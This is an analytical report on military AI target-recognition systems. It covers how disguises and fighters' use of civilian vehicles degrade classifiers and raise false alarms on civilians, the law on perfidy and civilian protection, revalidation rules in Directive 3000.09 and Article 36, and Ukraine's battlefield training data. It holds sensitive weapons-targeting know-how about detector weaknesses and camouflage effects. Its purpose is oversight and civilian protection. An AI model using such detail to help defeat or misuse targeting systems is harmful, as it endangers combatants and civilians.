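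A hypothetical road carries 40 enemy vehicles, all army trucks, and 400 civilian pickups. The software flags 90 percent of army trucks and 1 percent of pickups as enemy. Then the enemy moves the crews of 30 trucks into pickups, and the software finds only 9 of the 40 enemy vehicles. Developers collect 1,000 images of pickups to retrain it. Most come from drone video of assaults, so 900 show enemy pickups and 100 show civilian ones.

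If nothing in the images separates the two groups, a well-fitted network gives every pickup a score of about 0.9, the military share in its training data. With a threshold of 0.8, the software flags every pickup on the road, though only 30 in 430, or 7 percent, are military. A more realistic network would find a partial clue, such as an anti-drone cage. Suppose 80 percent of enemy pickups and 10 percent of civilian pickups have one, because civilian drivers fear drones too.

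| Software and traffic | Enemy vehicles flagged, of 40 | Civilian pickups flagged, of 400 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, enemy in army trucks | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| Old model, 30 crews in pickups | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Retrained, pickups look identical | 39 | 400 | 9% |
| Retrained, cages give a partial clue | 33 | 40 | 45% |

The retraining that uses cages raises the number of targets found from 9 to 33, a success by that measure, but it also raises the number of civilian pickups flagged from 4 to 40. If the drone threat leads another 20 percent of civilian drivers to fit cages, the software would flag 120 civilian pickups, even though neither the enemy nor the software has changed.

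Developers could miss this in an ordinary test. If they test the model on pickups in the same 9-to-1 mix as the training images, about 99 percent of its alarms on pickups are right. On the road, only 24 of 64 are right, or about 38 percent.

More images of local civilian pickups would make the scores more accurate. If the images matched the proportions of civilian and enemy pickups on the real road, identical pickups would score about 0.07, and the software would flag none of them, so it would miss the enemy's pickups again. No threshold can flag one of two identical pickups and spare the other, so the force has to accept those misses or find evidence outside the image.

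Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Military Academy, similarly warned RFE/RL that an algorithm that learns to recognize military buses should not label school buses as military. The problem is already relevant to products in use. CSIS lists infantry, "civilian automobiles" and minivans among the target types that the Ukrainian targeting kit ZIR can identify. An operator could use these labels to spare civilian cars as well as to attack them, and CSIS reports that people still decide whether to engage. But the operator cannot learn who is inside a vehicle from a correct "minivan" label.

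The mechanism behind this drift follows from how classifiers learn and how Russian vehicles have changed, but no one has published a measurement of how large the drift is in a military recognizer.

### Ruses, perfidy and the duties of the attacker

The law permits most of the deceptions described here. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine, allows ruses of war and names camouflage and decoys as examples. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading the enemy to believe that the law protects someone or something, with the intent to betray that belief. Pretending to be a civilian is one of the treaty's examples. As Biggerstaff explains, a wooden launcher is a lawful ruse because it doesn't look like something the law protects, and it invites attack.

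It is harder to say whether using civilian vehicles is perfidy. Uniformed soldiers who drive to an assault in a car, firing as they approach, are not posing as civilians. Soldiers who dress as farmers to get close enough to shoot are committing perfidy if they then kill or wound someone. Jackson, in *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts*, counts this use of civilian status among the most serious violations. The prohibition is narrow, however. Biggerstaff's article for the Lieber Institute notes that it does not cover feigning an injury to escape, and it is unclear whether it covers failed attempts to kill. By the same reasoning, soldiers who put on civilian clothes only to slip past a drone may not be committing perfidy, though they make it harder for later drones to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

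*The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (Corn, 2023) describes the war crime of perfidy as an incentive for fighters to distinguish themselves from civilians. Recognition software depends on that distinction, but it may also weaken the incentive. If drones reliably destroy whatever looks military, fighters have more to gain by looking like civilians, and the legal penalty applies to only some of those who do.

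Under Article 51 of the protocol, an enemy's violations do not release the attacker from its obligations toward civilians. Under Article 50, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and the presence of some fighters in a population does not deprive the rest of protection. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but in 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

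A pickup that carries fighters into battle is therefore a lawful target, but an identical pickup in the next street remains protected. A score of 0.9 from the retrained model in the example cannot remove the doubt about whether a given pickup is a lawful target, because the score mostly reflects which pictures the developers happened to collect. The commander needs other evidence about that vehicle. If none is available, the duty to treat people as civilians when in doubt weighs against attacking.

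### Setting a lifetime and an expiry date

Planners can estimate a model's lifetime before they send it to war, even if the estimate is rough. Suppose it finds a share r of enemy vehicles at first. Each week the enemy alters a share a of the vehicles still in their old form, and the model misses every altered one. After t weeks the model finds a share

r(1 − a)ᵗ.

With r = 0.9 and a = 0.05, the share drops to 60 percent about eight weeks after the training images are taken. If labeling and testing take three of those weeks, the unit gets less than five weeks of use. If the enemy alters 10 percent a week (a = 0.10), the unit gets less than one week.

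This formula counts only missed targets. A model can keep finding most of the enemy while its false alarms on civilian vehicles rise, as with the cages. The force should set a separate limit on false alarms, estimate when the model might reach it, and use the earlier of the two dates. Once the fighting starts, the force should correct both estimates using labeled samples.

An expiry date makes someone decide whether to keep using an old model. Without one, the unit keeps using it by default, even if it is failing in ways nobody has noticed. The date can fall in the middle of a battle, when switching off the software could get people killed. Planners can avoid most of that risk by restricting the model instead of disabling it. After the date, it might still mark objects for analysts, but a weapon could no longer use it to choose targets. The force also needs to define events that trigger revalidation,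 such as the first assault in civilian cars, because the enemy can change tactics suddenly before the model expires.

### Learning about new variants early

Evidence of a change often appears before the change is widespread. The first public evidence of the striped trucks was a handful of photographs on social media. Soldiers at the front, captured equipment and repair workshops can provide more evidence. Someone has to pass this information to the developers, who may work for an outside company.

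Developers can make training images before they have many real ones. Stein and colleagues used an image editor to add foliage and netting to their photographs of plain vehicles. The detector's score on camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, with no loss on plain ones. Covering parts of the photographs with black bars instead raised it to 62.6, so a good part of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles. Such training is useful when nobody knows what the next disguise will look like.

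The editor did worse with multispectral camouflage, which is probably rare in the pictures it learned from. The score on those vehicles fell from 75.4 to 70.9. The researchers then tuned the editor on 14 pairs of images, each with a real camouflaged vehicle and an edited version without the camouflage. This raised the score on multispectral camouflage to as high as 79.8, but the score on camouflaged vehicles overall was lower than with the untuned editor. Even a few photographs of a new disguise can therefore be useful. The experiment included no civilian vehicles. A force worried about wrongful targeting should add the same nets and cages to pictures of local civilian cars, so that the detector doesn't learn to treat them as signs of an enemy.

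### Features that are expensive to change

Repainting equipment is cheap, so a model that relies on color can fail within days. An army can't easily shorten a rocket launcher, give a tank wheels instead of tracks, or run an engine without heat. Developers can make a model rely more on these features by varying color and surface pattern in the training images, or by adding a sensor that barely registers paint. TWZ notes that the stripes may not affect infrared cameras, especially at longer wavelengths.

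A feature that is hard for the enemy to change is a safe basis for an attack only if it is also rare among civilian vehicles in that theater. A military truck and a logging truck may share a chassis and an engine, in which case length and heat would not distinguish them. Planners can check how rare a feature is only with images of the civilian vehicles in that theater.

A disguise can itself become a clue. TWZ points out that a drone could learn to hunt for striped trucks, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) found a similar trade-off with printed patches meant to hide cars from a detector. Larger and more opaque patches confused the vehicle detector more, but they were easier to find for a second detector trained to look for patches. Relying on a disguise to identify targets is risky, because the enemy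 can drop the pattern at any time and some civilian trucks on the same roads may carry bold designs of their own.

### Using several sensors together

Camouflage that works against one sensor may fail against another. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that carried three kinds of camera. One recorded 25 narrow bands of mostly near-infrared light, one recorded polarization, which differs between metal and leaves, and one recorded heat. A separate detector searched each camera's images. The system accepted a target if the results of at least two detectors matched in location and type, or if one detector's confidence was above 75 percent.

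On five kinds of small, camouflaged target, the combination of cameras had a mean average precision of 82.7, compared with 77.2 for the best single camera. It found 70 percent of the targets, compared with 52 to 62 percent for the single cameras. In one scene the heat camera missed a metal tank, probably because bare metal gives off little infrared radiation. The other cameras could make up for such gaps.

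The researchers present agreement between cameras as a way to reduce false alarms, but their overall results don't show a reduction. About 90 percent of the combined system's detections were right, compared with 92 percent for two of the cameras alone. The combined system found more targets but still missed three in ten. The training and test images came from the same collection. Every vehicle type in it counted as a target, so the experiment didn't measure the rate of false alarms on civilian traffic.

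Extra cameras help most when the enemy hides a military vehicle, because a net that looks like leaves may still reflect light or hold heat differently. They help much less when the enemy uses an ordinary pickup, which has the same paint, metal and engine heat as a civilian one, so three detectors can all make the same mistake. To tell the two pickups apart, the force needs a different kind of information, such as where the vehicle came from, who got into it, or what its occupants said over the radio.

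## Deciding when a system must be validated again

When combatants start attacking in civilian cars, someone has to decide whether earlier test results still apply. Validation means showing by test that a system performs acceptably for a stated use in stated conditions, which are called its operating envelope. Revalidation repeats the tests when the use or the conditions change. Testing takes time, aircraft and skilled people that a force at war also needs elsewhere, so it helps to agree beforehand on what will trigger a retest.

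### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains some of the most detailed public rules, and its testing section covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" who take practicable countermeasures. A test on clean, parked tanks would not meet that standard. Testers must also look for unplanned behavior.

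Other parts of the section are less strict. Testers must confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so if the requirements mention only deserts, software that fails in snow can still pass. The directive sets no maximum error rate, sample size or list of environments. Its glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, but it does not specify an acceptable level.

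After the initial operational test, in which ordinary troops try the weapon in field-like conditions, any change to the system must go through "appropriate" verification, validation and testing to show that critical safety features still work. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, directs this work. Testers are to use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. These tools save time, but in the radar study by Camus and colleagues, the real error rate was about twice the simulated one.

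Testers must also identify any new "operating state", meaning the system's own status, such as searching or tracking. Each new or revised state needs tailored tests. If the ways the system can move between states change, the chief tester may order a new operational test of the whole system.

No clause explicitly mentions changes that a model learns from data, but "any further changes to the system" is hard to read as excluding retraining, which alters the model's parameters. It is less clear whether retraining also creates a new operating state, because a retrained network can have exactly the same modes as before. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives machine learning as an example of a change that requires new tests.

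As a safety measure, the directive also requires testers to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new input data. This would help a force whose recognizer fails the first time it snows. But a quickly retrained model can still perform badly, as the hypothetical pickup example showed.

### A new environment with unchanged software

The directive does not automatically require a retest when a force moves a weapon from the desert to a snowy forest without changing its software. The military service that owns the weapon must provide for monitoring to identify when changes to the system's design "or operational environment" call for more testing. After such a move, the service must therefore judge whether more testing is needed, and it may conclude that the old tests are good enough.

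The directive does not specify how different the environment has to be, how quickly the service must decide, or whether it must first collect local images. The service making the decision also wants to use the weapon, though it has to coordinate with the chief tester and the under secretary for research and engineering, which gives people outside the service some influence.

A separate provision requires the commanders of American forces in each region to use these weapons consistently with how they were designed, tested and certified. If all the tests took place in deserts, using the weapon in snow arguably breaks this rule. A commander could answer that the tests covered "ground vehicles" and that a tank in snow is still a ground vehicle.

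Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Lawyers could argue about whether an unchanged weapon in a new country is a modified version. The officials' approval covers the intended environment, which favors a new review. But the review takes place before "fielding", defined as making a weapon available for operational use or placing it into such use, and a weapon already in use may never be fielded again.

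Many weapons are exempt from the senior review, including purely semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised weapons that defend manned bases or vehicles by shooting at incoming equipment. A Patriot battery like the one that shot down the Tornado would probably be exempt. The testing and monitoring rules still apply to exempt weapons.

Stand-alone decision aids appear to escape even these rules, because they are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would require a new definition, and it could subject software that only recommends targets to the same testing rules as the missile that hits them.

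### The waiver for urgent military need

In cases of urgent military need, certain senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the testing requirements, the duty to monitor or the legal review, so on paper a force can't use it to send an untested weapon to war.

A waiver does remove an independent check on the tests. Before fielding, three senior reviewers must normally verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and that a monitoring regime can detect changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use". After a waiver, the service still has to test and monitor, but the reviewers no longer have to confirm that it has. Urgent need is most likely at the start of a war in an unfamiliar place, when the old training data may fit worst.

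Outsiders can't tell how often any of this happens. The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, according to Breaking Defense. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, as reported in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department was still sharing little.

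Experts who welcomed the 2023 revision told Breaking Defense that it clarified the process without imposing major new limits. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. By both accounts, the revision changed little of substance.

### The presidential order to rewrite it

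On June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to issue a new version within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline was September 3. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article from that week, treated the update as still to come. Public sources do not establish whether the Pentagon has issued it since, so it is unclear whether the 2023 text is still in force.

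The memorandum gives little guidance on when to retest. It calls for "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for national security AI. Officials will publish those methods only "where appropriate". The memorandum also orders agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but does not specify whether retesting a system for a new theater could count as one.

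The memorandum requires that all AI the national security agencies adopt be designed to be robust, which it defines as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This definition is potentially stronger than anything in the 2023 directive, because software built for the desert would have to perform at some level in snow, whatever its design requirements said. But the memorandum doesn't specify the level, so a system that finds only one tank in four would still meet the definition.

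A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary that a rushed update could compress testing and lead to friendly-fire or civilian deaths. He asked about decision aids that recommend targets as well as about weapons. He also warned that enemies might provoke such incidents so that host countries expel American forces. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the testing language as more cautious than the administration's earlier policy. The memorandum's wording supports both readings, and the outcome depends mostly on what the Pentagon writes into the directive.

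Whether a system is validated again also depends on the chief weapons tester's office, which decides which changes need new tests and sets the standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service. The administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. With a much smaller staff, the office would probably have to leave more of those judgments to the military services.

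Congress may write its own rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would put the senior review into law, set testing criteria and create a repository of failures and near misses. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more freedom.

A separate bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would require continuous monitoring for changes in the environment that call for new tests or a new legal review. The weapons it covers include those that use AI to recommend targets. It would also require a commander's independent review before a weapon uses force in a materially larger area. Even under this bill, officials would have to judge when a new environment is different enough to need a test.

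### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires countries that have joined the protocol to review new weapons. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, and only a minority are known to have a formal procedure. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the Pentagon intends to acquire or modify a weapon the directive covers.

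The article does not mention software, retraining or a change of theater. In its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) interprets the article broadly to include weapons that a state modifies after they have passed a review. Under this interpretation, a retrained recognizer may need a new review, though a lawyer might reasonably decide that correcting a spelling mistake on the operator's screen does not require one.

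It is harder to decide whether an unchanged recognizer needs another review when it is used in a new place. Under a strict reading of Article 36, no review would be due because the weapon is not new. The commander must still take precautions before each attack, and those would have to account for conditions such as snow or a crowded street. The ICRC's guide supports a different view, because it says that reviewers cannot judge a weapon apart from the way a force expects to use it. Lawyers who approved a weapon for open desert with few civilians have not considered its use in a city.

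The argument for a new review is stronger for autonomous weapons than for rifles. A rifle's legality depends little on the landscape, since the soldier decides whom to shoot, but an autonomous weapon has to distinguish a launcher from a bus by itself. Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders argue in *The Utility of Weapons Reviews in Addressing Concerns Raised by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the review of such a weapon must therefore also consider the law of targeting. If they are right, the review depends on error rates, and its conclusions are no longer supported when those rates no longer apply. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that states should review decision aids under Article 36 too.

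The strict reading has a practical advantage. A full legal review can take months, and a force that needed one for every new valley or change in the weather might stop reporting the changes. Lawyers could avoid this by attaching conditions to their approval, such as "daylight, no snow, fewer than a stated number of civilian vehicles per hour". Only a move outside those conditions would need a new review. This works only if the lawyers receive test results for each condition.

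### Allied policies and the Geneva talks

British policy comes closest to addressing the problem explicitly. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires regular review and testing of a system's performance limits, particularly when the system learns over time or when forces deploy it in new contexts. That wording covers unchanged software in a new theater, but it doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

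NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI require testing within "well-defined use cases" throughout a system's life. The American directive has a nearly identical principle. Under either, a force can avoid a retest by defining the use broadly. If the use is "finding military vehicles," a system tested in the desert can move to the forest without a retest. Defining it as "finding military vehicles on open sand, viewed from an angle of 15 to 30 degrees" would exclude the forest.

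The American-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) is not legally binding, but more than 50 states have endorsed it. It recommends using processes such as monitoring to check that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that keep learning. It has no comparable recommendation for a system that stays the same while its surroundings change.

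Units may have very little guidance beyond national policy. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, offers five draft procedures for units that use AI in targeting because formal doctrine does not yet include them.

Binding international rules are at least two years away. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to produce a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The drafters could still specify whether a new environment requires a new review, which Article 36 does not settle.

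### Four ways to trigger a retest

Existing rules mostly leave the decision to judgment, so a force has to set its own triggers for retesting. It can retest after any change on a predefined list, when new images differ too much from the training data, when local accuracy falls, or on a fixed date.

A list of changes that require a retest might include the sensor, flight height, region, ground cover, enemy equipment, civilian traffic and software version. Staff can check most of these from maps and a calendar before the first flight, at almost no cost. The retests themselves can be expensive, and some will be unnecessary. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a steeper angle reduced accuracy far more than a new radar band did, so treating the two alike wastes effort. A list also misses changes its writers didn't think of and gradual ones, such as a few more cages on trucks each week. If its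 entries are vague, a commander in a hurry can argue that the new region does not "substantially differ" from the old one.

Measuring the distance between old and new images can reveal differences that nobody listed, such as an unusual crop or smoke from burning fields. It needs no labels, so a unit can do it within days of its first flights. Choosing how much distance should prompt a retest is difficult. Developers can measure the distances between parts of the old data, such as different months and districts, and note how far apart two parts can be before accuracy drops too low. A retest is then due when the new images are farther from the old ones than that. This limit is only a guide, and the method can miss the cases described earlier, such as rare vehicles and pickups that fighters have taken over.

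A fall in local accuracy is the most direct evidence that a system must be validated again. If labelers learn who was using each vehicle, the fall can also reveal that fighters have changed vehicles. The force should set a limit on false alarms for each type of civilian object, rather than a limit on overall accuracy. The main drawback is delay, because the software is already in use and people may die before there are enough labeled cases to show the problem. Frequent checks also produce false warnings. If a weekly check has a 5 percent chance of a false warning, the chance of at least one in half a year is about 74 percent. The unit can respond to a first warning by labeling a larger sample instead of starting a full retest.

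A fixed expiry date requires no measurement. It catches slow changes and neglect, and planners can book aircraft and test teams months ahead. But it forces retests even when nothing has changed, and it does not respond to sudden changes. If a 90-day approval begins ten days before the first snow, the unit can use the software in snow for 80 days before anyone has to retest it.

No single trigger covers all four situations, but together they can cover most of them. The list and the distance measure can be used to decide whether a unit may start using the software in a new place, since they need few or no local labels. Accuracy checks and the expiry date then apply during use. To limit testing, a trigger can lead first to a small test, with a full retest only if the software does poorly on the small one or the change is obviously large.

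### Four changes, and how much to test

In a full retest, testers remeasure the error rates for every class of object in the new conditions. They also check the score threshold, the filter for unfamiliar objects, and how well operators catch mistakes. A limited retest covers only what the change could have affected. The table applies the triggers to four invented cases. In each case, a unit has a system validated for its old conditions.

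| Change | On a typical list? | Large distance from training data? | Fall in measured accuracy? | Expiry date | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New infrared camera, same place | Yes | Possibly | Only after use begins | No help | Limited |
| First snow, same place and software | Only if it includes ground cover | Yes | Yes, but late | Helps only by chance | Full |
| New enemy launcher, same software | Yes | No, too few images | Slowly, as missed targets | Helps only by chance | None until retraining, then limited |
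| Open desert to city | Yes | Yes | Yes, but late | No help | Full, with a new legal review |

**New sensor.** The unit replaces its infrared camera with a newer model of the same kind and flies at the same height over the same district. The vehicles, people and terrain are unchanged, so testers only need to find out how the new camera changes the images. They can mount both cameras on one drone and film the same 1,000 vehicles, including many civilian ones. If the software gives the same answer with both cameras for 960 vehicles, any new false alarms must be among the other 40, so testers find out what those 40 really are. They also check a random sample of the 960, in case the old error rates have drifted. The threshold and the filter need checking too, because a new camera can shift the scores they depend on.

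If the unit replaces the infrared camera with radar, the software would need new training data and a full retest, because the two kinds of image have little in common. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate testing for changes made to a system after its initial operational test, such as this one.

A system validated between June and October needs a full retest when it snows in November, even if the software, the sensor and the enemy are the same. Snow changes the appearance of every vehicle, civilian and military, and of the ground around it, so no part of the old test is safe to carry over. Maven's poor results in Ukraine's snow suggest this.

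Testers can do most of the revalidation before November by filming tractors, buses and borrowed military vehicles in snow elsewhere. When the snow arrives, they can confirm the results with a smaller local sample. The system doesn't need retesting for later snowfalls if that sample included similar snow, but it may need retesting for mud and slush in March.

The directive's wording is poorly suited to changes in environment. It requires testing after a camera swap that might lower performance by a few points, but the directive requires only that someone monitor whether testing is necessary when a system moves into snowy conditions.

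**New enemy vehicle.** The enemy introduces a rocket launcher that is missing from the training data. The software may overlook the launcher or call it a tank, but the launcher is a lawful target either way. As long as the software is not changed, its false-alarm rate on civilian vehicles stays the same. Warning crews that the software may miss the launcher is therefore enough, and a retest would occupy people who could be photographing it.

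The system should get a limited retest when developers retrain the software to find the launcher, or when the unit lowers the score threshold to catch more launchers, because either change can put civilian trucks at risk. The retest should cover the launcher, the civilian trucks that resemble it, and a fixed set of older classes to check that the model still recognizes them. Retraining won't solve the problem if the enemy's new vehicle is an ordinary pickup.

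Moving a system from open desert to a city changes almost everything at once. Buildings hide vehicles and force the drone to look down more steeply, civilian traffic far outnumbers military traffic, and people are close to nearly every target. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, even the best network did badly when only the scene changed. The move warrants a full retest, which should measure how often the software misses people near a target, because commanders may rely on the software when they estimate civilian harm. Testers also need to watch operators work at the city's rate of alarms, because an analyst who had two minutes for each alarm in the desert might have ten seconds in the city.

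The case for a new legal review is also strongest here. The intended environment "substantially differs" from the one officials approved, so an autonomous weapon subject to the senior review should go through it again, even if the software is identical. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from that review, and the directive's legal review applies only when the Pentagon acquires or modifies a weapon. The Pentagon's lawyers should still see the new error rates, because they approved the weapon for a place where the objects it mistook for targets were usually empty patches of sand.

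## Updating the model during the fighting

Testing a retrained model can take days, and a force at war may not want to wait. During testing, the enemy can put nets over more of its vehicles, and new footage arrives that would improve the model further. Such a force repeats a cycle of collecting footage, labeling it, retraining the model, testing the new version and sending it to the units that use it. Ukraine's cycle is the best documented.

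### How Ukraine runs the cycle

Ukraine has more than 9,000 drones in the air, according to Euromaidan Press. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) puts the archive of combat drone video at more than two million hours, with over five terabytes added every day. Only a small part of it is labeled. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine) describes Avengers Labs, a training platform with 5 million labeled frames. Most come from DELTA, the system Ukrainian units use to share video and sightings, and the ministry keeps adding more. At one frame per second, two million hours of video contain 7.2 billion frames, so 5 million would be less than one in a thousand.

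A developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that cleaning and labeling data, along with training, always takes the most time and money. He said the difficulty is getting enough clean, properly labeled data, rather than enough raw data. The outlet interviewed more than a dozen developers, drone makers and military insiders and concluded that battlefield data often varies widely in quality. It also reports that the data is often scattered across databases and units.

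Companies submit their training and validation code to be run on the ministry's platform and do not receive the footage itself, as an official explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. The official said developers cannot copy or extract the data, although Ritters writes of "direct access" for allies. More than 30 Ukrainian companies use the platform, and three products tested there are now in use at the front, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform*.

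Ukraine's defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced on March 12, 2026 that allies could train models on the data too (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*, 2026). Britain became the first foreign partner on Avengers Labs. The two countries signed an agreement on August 24, and a month later the British defense ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine anonymizes the data and releases it after a delay to protect its soldiers. Because of the delay, British developers will see a new disguise later than Ukrainian units do.

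A second platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, runs on software from the American company Palantir. When it opened in January 2026, it covered only aerial threats, mainly Shahed attack drones, and admitted only Ukrainian companies (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). By June, more than 100 companies had access. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* says the images cover different weather, times of day and sensors. That variety should help models trained on them cope with covariate shift.

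Little information about testing is public. The ministry reports that a detector trained on the Avengers data processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. It repeats the 70 percent detection rate it gave in 2025 but does not give a false alarm rate.

Few sources say how long an update takes, and their figures measure different steps. CSIS describes Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to record enough examples for training, and then upgrades all the stations remotely. Britain's defense laboratory, Dstl, has built ANVIL, a system that lets soldiers retrain a drone's recognition model themselves. Dstl's *Developing drone technology for future warfare* says they can add new targets and adapt to changed conditions within 24 hours, and that three Army units are receiving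 the equipment. Defence Blog's *U.S. military adopts Raft system for battlefield computer vision tasks* reports an American company's claim that troops can adapt its models "in real time" without data scientists. Project Maven's team made six updates in about eight days in 2017. None of these sources says how long was spent checking the new version for errors that could harm civilians.

### What the data carries into another war

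A T-72 has the same hull and turret everywhere, and many armies own Soviet-designed equipment, so part of what a model learns in Ukraine should be useful elsewhere. The trade site DroneXL (2026) notes that the videos also show targets reacting to attack, such as drivers swerving and soldiers leaping from trenches. Data on aerial targets probably transfers best, because a Shahed has the same shape in any country and the sky contains fewer civilian objects than a road. However, a model trained on winter skies may do worse when the air behind the drone is hot.

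Data on people is likely to transfer worst. The ministry lists tanks, artillery, air defenses, infantry and aerial targets among the things its labeled frames cover, but no civilian objects. The developers may have labeled civilians too, but front-line footage would contain few of them because many residents have fled. A network trained on such footage would tend to label an unclear figure a soldier, for the same reason that the retrained model in the earlier example flagged every pickup. In a town where 2 percent of the people are soldiers, nearly all of those labels would be wrong.

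Ukraine's combat data is already reaching other users. A military training dataset open to NATO and Ukrainian users has gained more than 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage, according to Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI*. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, names the company involved as Enabled Intelligence. A defense source told Janes (2026) that Britain is considering the Avengers data for decision support and target identification. Russia's defense ministry has also opened combat drone data to Russian developers, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*.

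The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes one of the first British projects, a system that uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fiber-optic cables into sensors. Its first site is a British military base, where it is meant to detect protesters as well as spies. Footsteps near a Ukrainian trench are usually a soldier's, but near a British base they may be a dog walker's. This system doesn't select targets, so a false alarm only sends a guard to check the fence. A targeting model moved from Ukraine to a new setting would need the full comparison and local testing described earlier, no matter how much combat footage it was trained on.

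### How an update makes a model worse

Retraining changes the network's internal numbers to fit the new images. If developers train only on those images, the network can lose what it learned from older ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A model retrained in January on images of snowy fields may no longer tell tractors from launchers when the fields turn green in April, and a test on January images won't reveal the problem.

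The usual remedy is to mix old images into the new training set, so that the network minimizes

(1 − m) · L_new + m · L_old,

where L_new and L_old measure its errors on new and old images, and m sets the weight of the old ones. A larger m protects older skills but slows adaptation to the enemy's latest disguise. Forgetting may be a particular problem for the small models that some Ukrainian developers prefer, because a small network has less capacity for several seasons at once. Developers can instead keep separate summer and winter versions, but then someone has to decide which one to load during a thaw.

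Hurried labels do the most damage when civilian objects are common. Suppose a batch of images shows 200 enemy pickups and 1,800 civilian ones, and tired labelers get 10 percent of each group wrong. They mark 180 enemy pickups and 180 civilian ones as enemy, so half the pickups labeled "enemy" are civilian even though 90 percent of all the labels are correct. A network can partly average out random mistakes, but it will reproduce consistent ones, such as labeling every trailer under a tarpaulin a launcher. If the same people label the test images, the test will count the model's mistake as correct.

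A force can also create bad labels by treating every strike as proof that the target was correctly identified. The Ukrainian ministry reports that DELTA records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit every day, far too many to investigate one by one. The training archive includes strike videos, but the ministry does not explain in its public descriptions how labelers establish what a drone hit. A force might strike 100 vehicles that its software identified as launchers, 10 of which were tractors. If it files all 100 videos under "launcher", the next model will be trained on 10 tractors labeled as launchers. That model will probably flag more tractors, and the force will strike some of them and add those videos to the archive. Launchers that the software overlooked never enter the archive.

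Some strikes leave even less evidence to check. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* recounts an engineer's claim that ten drones flew without human control toward Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years earlier and sent back no video. Operators later inspected the area with other drones and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and one truck. The images the software processed in such a strike are destroyed with the drone, so nobody can find out why the software chose its target.

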